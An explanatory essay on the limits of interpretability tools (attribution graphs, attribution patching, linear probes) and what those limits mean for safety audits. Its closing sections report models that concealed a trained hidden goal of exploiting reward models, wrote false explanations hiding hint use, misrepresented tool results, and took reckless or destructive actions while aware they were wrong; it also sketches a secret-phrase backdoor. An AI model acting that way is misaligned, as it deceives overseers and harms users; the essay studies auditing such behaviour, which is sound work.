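Plateaus can occur even if most effects of one feature on another through a single MLP are straight lines, as they were in the experiments on Pythia, because many slightly curved steps can produce a very nonlinear result. Consistent with this, plateaus are more pronounced when there are more layers between the change and the measurement. For example, the function $g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ moves values below 0.5 slightly towards 0 and values above 0.5 slightly towards 1. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight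 line explains 98.8% of the variance in $g(x)$, but applying $g$ five times turns 0.4 into 0.03 and 0.6 into 0.97.

### Testing attribution graphs by changing features

The usual test of an attribution graph is to change a feature in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up all the paths between two features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

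This is good evidence that the graphs can be used to distinguish large effects from small ones. It is much weaker evidence about the sizes of the effects, because a Spearman correlation uses only the ranking. If every actual effect were ten times smaller than predicted, the correlation would still be 0.72. The influence score also ignores signs, so the test can't detect cases where one feature raises another but the graph predicts a decrease.

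A second test does compare sizes. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects on the residual stream at each later layer. Features in the replacement model could switch on or off in response. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

After one layer, the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever its length, so most of the error of 0.4 comes from the direction.

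Agreement got much worse over many layers. The predicted direction of change gradually became less accurate, but errors in the predicted size could become catastrophic, especially with larger dictionaries of features. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error than CLTs after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes the stream longer also increases the denominator, which limits the change's effect. In the replacement model, the denominator stays fixed, so it doesn't limit the effect. If each layer overstated the change by 20%, the errors would compound, and the prediction would be about six times too large after ten layers.

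Both tests probably make the graphs look better than they are. In the comparison of the two models, the researchers also froze attention patterns in the original model, so the test excludes every effect that works by changing where a head attends. One such effect determined whether the model agreed that a banana was yellow.

The other limit is the circularity described earlier. With attention frozen, direct edges are almost certain to pass, so only indirect effects test the graph.

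In their case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether other features moved in the expected direction. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should then have given 92, as if both ended in 6, but the answer was 91. The researchers could use the graph to identify the features that determine the last digit of the answer, but not to reliably predict which digit would replace it.

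*DifFRACT* ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell without freezing attention or normalisation. For each of 86 graphs, it removed each of the 30 most influential features at a single position in the original model and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29, giving 870 pairs per graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained an image feature and 0.55 for those that explained a text feature. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

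The score of 0.68 is close to the 0.72 for language, but this doesn't show that freezing attention matters little, because the models and graphs differ and the image test used only the most influential features in graphs from the researchers' own case studies. In the image test, the actual effects could also differ by a factor of ten or more among pairs with similar predicted influence, which confirms that a good ranking can coexist with large errors in size.

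### Why interventions use such large changes

Changing what a model writes often takes a much larger intervention than removing a feature. Setting a feature's activation to zero subtracts its contribution once, while multiplying the activation by −4, as in the Dallas example, subtracts it five times. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative multiples to suppress a behaviour, and they often added new features at well above their usual activations. In their acronym example, multiplying a feature for producing the letter "A" by −1 had only a minor effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one.

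The researchers suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest continues to support the original answer. Plateaus or compensation could have the same result, since a moderate change might leave the model on the same plateau, or a backup might replace what the researchers removed.

Image models can require even larger factors. *DifFRACT* multiplied cat features by −60, which subtracts 61 times their original contribution, and the cat disappeared from 89% of the images. If effects were linear over that range, setting the features to zero would have had 1/61 of the effect.

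A change this large might damage the output whichever features it targets, so controls are important. In an experiment on reflections, multiplying two weakly connected features by −30 left all 85 images unchanged, while multiplying the main reflection features by the same factor weakened or removed many reflections. But in an experiment on colour, where the factor was −80, the results depended heavily on how the researchers selected the features. Multiplying four features, three of them from the attribution graph, destroyed the object in 14% of images. When the researchers instead chose the three by comparing the prompt with a neutral one, the intervention destroyed the object in 76%.

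As in the Dallas example, such large interventions are better evidence for a feature's role than for the size of its edges. They also affect unrelated features through normalisation. In the earlier example, adding a component of length 12 to a stream of length 5 shrank everything else to 38% of its previous value, so a change in the output may come partly from the shrinking of other features.

### Estimating effects from gradients

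Testing every component separately is expensive, because each test requires running the model again. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the model's internal activations. Suppose researchers want to know what would happen if they replaced an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another prompt. The estimate is

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

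where $f$ is some measure of the output, such as the difference between two tokens' logits. This takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many components there are.

The estimate applies the slope at the starting point to the whole change, so it fails when the slope varies along the way. On a plateau, the slope is close to zero even if a larger change would have a big effect. The same happens when a token receives almost no attention, because the softmax is nearly flat there.

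Normalisation causes errors too. In the example with components of length 3 and 4, the slope of the first reading with respect to its own component is $4^2/5^3 = 0.128$. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing the first component will lower the reading by $3 \times 0.128 = 0.38$, but the reading actually falls by 0.6. Freezing the denominator gives exactly 0.6. Attribution patching is more accurate for removing the second component. It predicts that the first reading will rise to 0.98, close to the true value of 1.0, while the frozen denominator predicts no change.

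The gradient is least informative when a change is parallel to the whole residual stream vector. Halving the vector leaves its normalised value the same, so the slope in that direction is zero, and attribution patching predicts no effect even from removing the vector entirely. For such reasons, many researchers blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) says it is common to hear that LayerNorm "completely breaks things".

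Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation with their version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the right name, and replaced the residual stream before each layer with its value from another prompt. Attribution patching was no more accurate in this model than in a comparison model they had fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Most of the error must therefore come from other nonlinearities, presumably attention and the MLPs. However, the test replaced the whole stream at a token, so normalisation might matter more or less for smaller changes to single features.

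Integrated gradients reduces these errors by measuring the slope at several points between the old and new values and using the average:

$$\Delta f = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a f\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\,dt$$

Suppose a later feature computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and researchers raise $a$ from 0 to 3. The slope at the start is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Along the path, the slope is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$, 3, gives the true effect, 2. With enough points along the path, the result is exact for any single change of this kind, but ten points require about ten times as many gradient calculations as one.

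When several features change together, integrated gradients divides the total effect between them, which can hide how they interact. The table compares an AND feature, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with an OR feature, $\min(a + b, 1)$. Both inputs start at 1, and each number is how far the later feature falls.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Removing $a$, predicted from the slope | 1 | 0 |
| Removing $a$, true effect | 1 | 0 |
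| Removing $a$ and $b$, predicted from the slopes | 2 | 0 |
| Removing $a$ and $b$, true effect | 1 | 1 |
| Share of each input under integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The OR feature behaves like a component with a backup. Its slopes are zero and removing either input alone has no effect, so measuring slopes or removing one input at a time would miss its dependence on them. Integrated gradients assigns each input a share of the effect, and the shares add up to the correct total. But the shares are the same for AND, where the later feature needs both inputs, and OR, where either is enough. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove the inputs both separately and together.

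## What linear probes show about the computation behind a feature

A linear probe reads a property from a single layer, while attribution graphs and patching trace the effect of one feature on another. A successful probe is good evidence that the layer represents the property linearly, but much weaker evidence about how the model computed the property or whether later layers use it.

### How researchers train a probe

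To train a past-tense probe, for example, researchers record the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer and one token of each labelled text. They then leave the model unchanged and choose weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that the score $w \cdot x + c$ is high for past-tense verbs and low for others.

There are several ways to choose the weights. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

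$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The rows of $X$ are the recorded vectors, $Y$ contains the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A simpler method subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive ones.

The probe's accuracy, the share of new texts it classifies correctly, measures how well a flat boundary separates the two groups of vectors on that dataset and at that layer. A probe can also do well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

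### XOR: a linear reading of a nonlinear computation

Suppose $a$ is 1 if a statement is true, and $b$ is 1 if the prompt asks the model to lie. An obedient model should answer "True" when exactly one of these is 1. This function is called XOR (exclusive or).

XOR is not a linear function of $a$ and $b$. Any linear function $f(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b + c$ satisfies

$$f(1,0) + f(0,1) = f(0,0) + f(1,1)$$

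because both sides equal $w_a + w_b + 2c$. To classify XOR correctly, both values on the left would have to be above the threshold and both values on the right below it, so the two sums couldn't be equal. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear fit explains none of the variance, compared with two-thirds for AND.

A hidden layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to compute it:

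$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad \text{XOR} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ reads XOR perfectly. If this hidden layer is part of an MLP that writes $h_1 - 2h_2$ to its own direction in the residual stream, the accuracy of a linear probe on the stream rises from at most 75% before the MLP to 100% after it. The step from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to XOR is linear, but the model uses two thresholds to compute $h_1$ and $h_2$.

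A probe can find XOR even when no part of the model computed it as a separate feature. Since $\text{XOR} = a + b - 2\,\text{AND}$, a probe can read XOR from any layer that contains $a$, $b$ and their AND. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Marks reported that probes could read the XOR of two features even where it had no obvious use in the model. One reply suggested that these XORs arise naturally when a model computes many features in superposition.

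This can make probes fail on new kinds of text. If researchers train a truth probe only on honest prompts, $b$ is always 0, so $a$ and XOR have identical labels and the probe could learn either. On prompts that ask for a lie, the labels are opposite. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason this failure may be less common than feared. In its toy model, the weight vector for reading XOR was about 2.4 times as long as the one for reading a single feature, and probe training usually penalises large weights, which would favour learning $a$.

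### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Attention heads and MLPs take their inputs from the residual stream through matrices, so a successful probe shows that a later component could extract the property in one linear step, but not that any component does. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech in an example from Barez and colleagues.

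*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three claims. Suppose a probe predicts the height of the object a robot is supposed to pick up. Weak decodability means the probe works on examples like those in its training data. Strong decodability means it still works after a targeted change, such as replacing "pick up the red mug" with "pick up the blue bowl". A probe that only tracks the mug would fail this test. Steerability means changing the probed signal changes what the robot does.

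To test whether a language model uses a property, researchers can remove the direction a probe found for it and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, note that in earlier experiments of this kind, a probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how important the property was for the task. They examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, on prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared only 12, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

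Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer to 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Some of this difference is expected because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 9%. The low overlap between the lists is therefore better evidence than the difference in effects.

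Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models through training. From step 1,000 onwards, probes for the property being studied had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Xun then added the probe's direction to the residual stream. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this affected the answer no more than adding a random direction of the same length. In four others it made the answers worse. The largest model's own answers started near chance, at 0.52, so probes could detect the property long before the model could use it to answer. But Xun changed only one direction at one place, so a fully trained model might still use the property in some other form.

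*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes were nearly perfect in every layer of two models that handle both text and images. Changing the activations along a single direction selectively affected the output in Chameleon-7B, but changing them along either one or 16 directions did not do so in BAGEL. This difference could not be seen from the probes' accuracy.

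A failed linear readout doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models, using vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten of the 72 task-model combinations, the vectors worked, but linear readouts based on the model's output step couldn't recover the answer from its activations. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of these, and no method recovered it in the other five.

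### Tracing the circuit behind a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how a probed direction arises by building attribution graphs that end at the probe's score instead of the next token. They used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning at the last token of each text. For each concept, they traced the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, because a later layer may only carry forward what an earlier one added.

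For each prompt, they also built an ordinary graph that explained the next token. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. The results for two of the concepts in Gemma were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
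| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separate mechanisms. The second and third rows support this for toxicity, but the comparison leaves out the features that the graphs share. The toxicity graphs shared about 166 features, and about 190 appeared only in the probe's graph. Removing the shared features lowered the score the most. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score. The test also covers only the next token, and a concept that doesn't affect that token may affect a later one.

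The graphs can show what a probe has learned. Much of the toxicity probe's score came from two first-layer features, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The researchers trained the probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences with the same meaning so that it wouldn't rely on topic words. It seems to have relied on offensive words instead, since these are what differs within a pair.

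For sentiment and reasoning, lists of active features predicted the probe's scores poorly. In Gemma, they explained at most 23% of the variance for sentiment, and only 8% at the layer where the researchers had traced sentiment. For reasoning, they explained at most 14%. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on good and bad film reviews. The researchers suggest that sentiment depends on whole sentences, including negation and metaphor, so a list of active features misses much of it. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time, so there was little to explain.

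The step from the residual stream to the probe's score is exactly linear, with no threshold at the end. The earlier steps are linear only when attention, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinearities are frozen, as usual. This limits the explanation, as the XOR network shows. When only $a$ is present, $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, so $a$ adds 1 to the score. When both features are present, both neurons are on, and freezing them in that state gives $2 - a - b$, so $a$ subtracts 1. As with the AND feature, each graph would be correct for its text, but neither would show that the probe reads XOR. Freezing attention also hides why heads moved information about the concept to the last token, where the probe reads it.

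### Explaining the probe versus explaining the model

Researchers can explain a probe's output with SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. If the probe is linear and its inputs are SAE features, feature $j$ gets the score

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the probe, $x_j$ its activation on this text, and $\bar{x}_j$ its average activation on some background texts. This is an exact account of the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether it also predicts the effect of changing the features in the model.

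In one experiment, a sentiment probe was trained on SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews. Each of 116 features was then increased at the last token to measure how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". Average SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of the effects (rank correlation 0.26) and unrelated to their direction (−0.05). The probe's weights correlated more strongly with direction (0.41) than with size (0.10).

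The SHAP scores may have failed to predict the direction of effects because they were averaged over many texts. The averaged score is $w_j$ times the gap between the feature's average activation in those texts and in the background texts. Both sets came from the same dataset, so the gap is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to random. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but their correlation with the signed effects of the active features was still only 0.14.

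A second test used edited sentences. SHAP identified the changed features fairly well when the researchers added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence (AUROC 0.79), but it did little better than chance when they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence (0.52). They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and none of the correlations held up in repeated samples of 20 features. But it illustrates why an exact explanation of a linear probe's score does not fully explain a feature's effect on the output, which also depends on every layer after the probe.

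### Features that need more than one direction

Probes usually look for one direction per property, which can hide structure even when they succeed. Take the circles that language models use for the days of the week, and suppose the seven days are evenly spaced. Day $k$ is then at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

If Monday is day 0, its first coordinate is 1. The next highest value is 0.62, for Tuesday and Sunday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. Every other day can be separated the same way along its own direction, so seven linear probes would all be perfect. But no single direction represents the order of the days, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along Monday's direction. A researcher who looked only at the probes might conclude that the model has seven separate features.

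The circle matters for the computation. Moving two days forward is a rotation, which is a linear map. If the number of days to add comes from the text and the model represents it as an angle $\beta$, then adding it to the day's angle $\alpha$ requires products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested whether models use these circles and found that moving the internal vector around the circle changed the model's answers predictably.

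Another possibility is that features don't simply add up to the activation vector. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, extend the SAE's reconstruction with products of features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

Here $z_i$ are the feature activations, and $a_i$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are directions for single features, pairs and triples. To limit the number of weights, all pairs and triples share a set of 64 or 128 underlying directions. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are both active on "Starbucks", and their product adds a direction that neither feature adds alone.

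The researchers evaluated the features by picking the one that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative product reviews, and using it to classify the texts. They scored the results by F1, which goes up to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The table gives the gains over ordinary SAEs, averaged over six datasets and three types of SAE. The paper reports how much each method improves with five features instead of one, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

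| Model | Gain in F1 with one feature | Gain in F1 with five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

In Gemma, the largest and most recent of these models, the gain nearly disappeared with five features, and for one type of SAE it became a 7-point loss. Even with one feature, PolySAE did worse on product reviews for two of the three SAE types. In one case the score fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

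Adding the products also didn't make the reconstructions more accurate. The error was lower than an ordinary SAE's in only 3 of 12 comparisons and higher in 7. If activation vectors contained a lot of structure that sums of features miss, the products should have reduced the error. PolySAE seems to learn individual features that match human categories better, at least in the smaller models, but this is weak evidence that the models themselves combine features by multiplication.

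### Linear and nonlinear probes

A more direct way to look for nonlinear structure is to train a more flexible probe on the same activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of activations to the linear score:

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \dots$$

If a polynomial probe is trained one order at a time with the earlier weights kept fixed, dropping every term above first order gives back the linear probe exactly. A second-order probe could compute XOR directly from $a$ and $b$, because $\text{XOR} = a + b - 2ab$.

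Polynomial probes of up to fifth order classified prompts as harmful or harmless slightly better than linear probes did on three of the four models tested. F1 rose from 88.0 to 88.9 for Gemma 3 27B, from 86.7 to 88.1 for gpt-oss-20b and from 83.2 to 84.5 for Llama 3.2 3B, but stayed at about 85.5 for Qwen3-30B. Accuracy rose by as much as 10% on particular categories of harm, so product terms matter in some cases even though the average gain is small. But every linear probe lost 10 to 12 points between the validation set and the test set, so how well a probe generalized to new data mattered far more here than whether it was linear.

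Other studies compared linear probes with small neural networks and found similarly small differences. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that the neural networks raised AUROC for the truthfulness of medical statements by an average of 0.037, with a clear improvement in only one of 16 conditions. In *MedProb* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, switching from linear probes to neural networks changed accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model and from 81.3% to 80.9% in another. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether probes could detect that an AI agent had read text with planted instructions. On new data, linear probes had a higher average AUROC (0.964) than nonlinear probes on the same layers.

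Some of these results may depend on how much data the probes were trained on. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for signs of students' misconceptions in language models' activations. With 565 examples, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, though by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tie on a small dataset may therefore only mean that the nonlinear probe had too little data to learn from.

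Linear probes also take very little compute, since they have only one weight per dimension, and more elaborate tools don't reliably beat them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features gave no consistent advantage over simple linear baselines.

The best argument for linear probes is that a nonlinear probe may compute the property itself. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows this in a time series forecasting model probed for properties such as volatility, a nonlinear function of the input. A nonlinear probe reached its top accuracy on the model's first internal vectors, before any attention or MLP layer, because it could recover the original numbers and calculate the volatility from them. Linear probes started at 30–42% accuracy (chance was 25%) and improved by 3 to 34 points after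 the MLP.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) favors linear probes for the same reason, although its nonlinear probes were more accurate and led to the same conclusions. In the XOR network, a nonlinear probe would be 100% accurate both before and after the hidden layer. A linear probe locates the computation because its accuracy rises from 75% to 100% across that layer, but it can't distinguish a layer that computed XOR from one that computed AND for some other purpose.

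## What the failures mean for safety audits

A safety audit looks for behaviour that a model's developer doesn't want, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. Most of the evidence comes from watching what the model does in tests, but auditors also use features, attribution graphs and probes to look inside it. These tools can support three kinds of claim:

- A mechanism exists. For example, the model has a feature for recognising tests, and this feature changes its behaviour.
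- A mechanism explains a known behaviour. For example, the model misreported a result because it copied its own earlier answer.
- A mechanism is absent. For example, the model has no hidden goal, and no secret phrase triggers harmful behaviour.

Researchers can check that a mechanism exists, or that it explains a behaviour, by changing the relevant features in the original model. For these claims, the linear tool only has to suggest the right experiment. A claim that a mechanism is absent depends much more on the tool's accuracy, because no single experiment can confirm it.

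### Why absence is harder to show

Suppose an auditor changes some features and measures how much a harmful output changes:

$$\Delta f = L + R$$

$L$ is the change the linear tool predicts. $R$ is everything else, including joint effects, threshold crossings, changes in attention and whatever the error nodes contain. To show that a mechanism exists, the auditor needs one case where $\Delta f$ is clearly not zero. If $L$ was wrong, the experiment fails and the auditor loses some time.

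To show that a mechanism is absent, an auditor has to establish that $\Delta f$ stays near zero for every relevant change on every relevant prompt. Because $R$ may be large even when $L = 0$, the auditor also needs an upper limit on $R$, which attribution graphs and probes don't provide.

Suppose a harmful feature computes $\text{ReLU}(t + c - 1.5)$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains a secret phrase and $c$ is 1 if the task involves code. On an ordinary coding task, the pre-activation is −0.5, so the feature is off and its slope with respect to $c$ is zero. A thousand graphs of ordinary coding tasks could therefore all be correct and still omit this feature.

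Rare behaviour is easy to miss even without a secret phrase. If it occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no example. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Few audits could study that many graphs by hand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that each graph takes a lot of human effort and conclude that this kind of interpretability doesn't scale.

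Auditors may also look for the wrong feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) got larger. A model could likewise have many features for deception, so an auditor who finds one of them inactive has learned little about the others.

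Feature labels can be wrong too. In their study of addition, the researchers could check every feature against every sum, but they still mislabelled some features when they worked from examples of text. They labelled one as a feature for sums ending in 5, when it was specifically for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such distinctions to be much harder to draw among the dozens of features related to refusal.

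### How each failure affects an audit

The table shows how the main failures of attribution graphs affect both explanations of known behaviours and claims that a mechanism is absent.

| Failure | Effect on an explanation | Effect on a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | The graph shows what a head copied, but not why it attended there | A feature that works by redirecting attention appears to do nothing |
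| Error nodes | The auditor can't trace the behaviour back to unfamiliar input | A harmful mechanism may lie in the unexplained part |
| Missing inactive features | The graph leaves out features whose suppression determined the answer | The auditor may not notice that something has switched off a safeguard |
| Flattened circuits | A computation with several steps looks like a direct lookup | An intermediate step, such as a plan, appears not to exist |
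| Errors that grow with depth | The predicted size of an effect many layers later may be badly wrong | A prediction of no effect on the output is unreliable |

Error nodes are a particular problem for audits, which often use strange inputs. For example, the altered words in the disguised harmful request produced almost nothing but error nodes. The model refused that request, so the missing explanation did little harm. If it had complied, the auditor would have known just as little about why.

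Frozen attention can hide the cause of a behaviour that matters for safety. In a November 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The cause was a change in attention. Refusal features at the query combined with harm-detection features at the key to lower the attention scores on the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. A graph with frozen attention would show that less information about the correct answer reached the output, but it would have no edge for the refusal feature's effect on attention. An auditor reading this graph might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the answer.

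With only two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. This is consistent with the model failing to retrieve the correct answer, but it doesn't rule out deliberate withholding on some questions. The intervention is better evidence than the accuracy because it identifies a feature that causes most of the errors.

### Models with a known problem

Researchers can test audit methods on models they have trained to misbehave. Anthropic's 2025 companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and avoided revealing this when asked. The researchers found features related to these flaws and traced how those features contributed to particular behaviours.

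This shows that the tools can help explain a hidden goal when researchers know it exists. Ameisen and colleagues credit Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein with developing the model, so the goal was known before the analysis began. The case is weaker evidence that an auditor would find an unknown goal, and it gives almost no reason to conclude that a model lacks a hidden goal when a similar search finds nothing.

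In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested whether transcoders could detect that training had changed a model. They trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing false explanations for its answers. The trained model answered correctly 98% of the time with a hint and 38% without one, and it never mentioned the hint.

They then applied CLTs that had been trained on the original model. Training had presumably added new computation where these CLTs reconstructed the new model's activations badly. The largest changes were in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active in the new one on every prompt tested.

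The method detected a change and roughly located it, but it couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format. About a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, so an auditor who didn't already know about the hints would mostly be looking at changes that weren't specific to them.

Reconstruction errors followed nearly the same pattern for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a concealment mechanism that doesn't depend on the hint's content. But a general change in format could produce a similar correlation. If both conditions share a pattern with a variance of 100, and each adds its own unrelated pattern with a variance of 1, the correlation is $100/101$, or 0.99.

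### What developers claim in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, presents attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Its case studies include misrepresented tool results and unexpected switches between languages.

Šekrst and Geld describe investigations of both problems with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description and then try to reconstruct the activation from it. In one case, the model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions suggested that it was using a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this. A graph with frozen attention is well suited to showing an auditor which information reached the output. It would be less useful for explaining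 why the model ignored the tool.

In the other case, an early version of the model treated an English speaker as if they were Russian. The descriptions led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. This is strong evidence because the researchers could inspect the data directly, and they probably wouldn't have found the fault if the descriptions had been wrong.

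The card also describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested, and repeated tests for deception and other bad behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites similar work on Claude Sonnet as a case where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

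If behaviour gets worse when researchers suppress a direction in the model's activations, that is good evidence that the direction matters, but a lack of change is harder to interpret. The model may represent the same thing in other features, later components may compensate, or the intervention may have been too small to move the activations out of a range where the output barely changes.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", but not from attribution graphs alone. The argument combines experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, the results of the alignment assessment, and evidence that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. If one part fails, the others still provide some support, unless they all miss the same problem.

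Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, rates the overall alignment risk as "very low". It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were wrong as it took them.

After a later cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its researchers searched the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single one. They have since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

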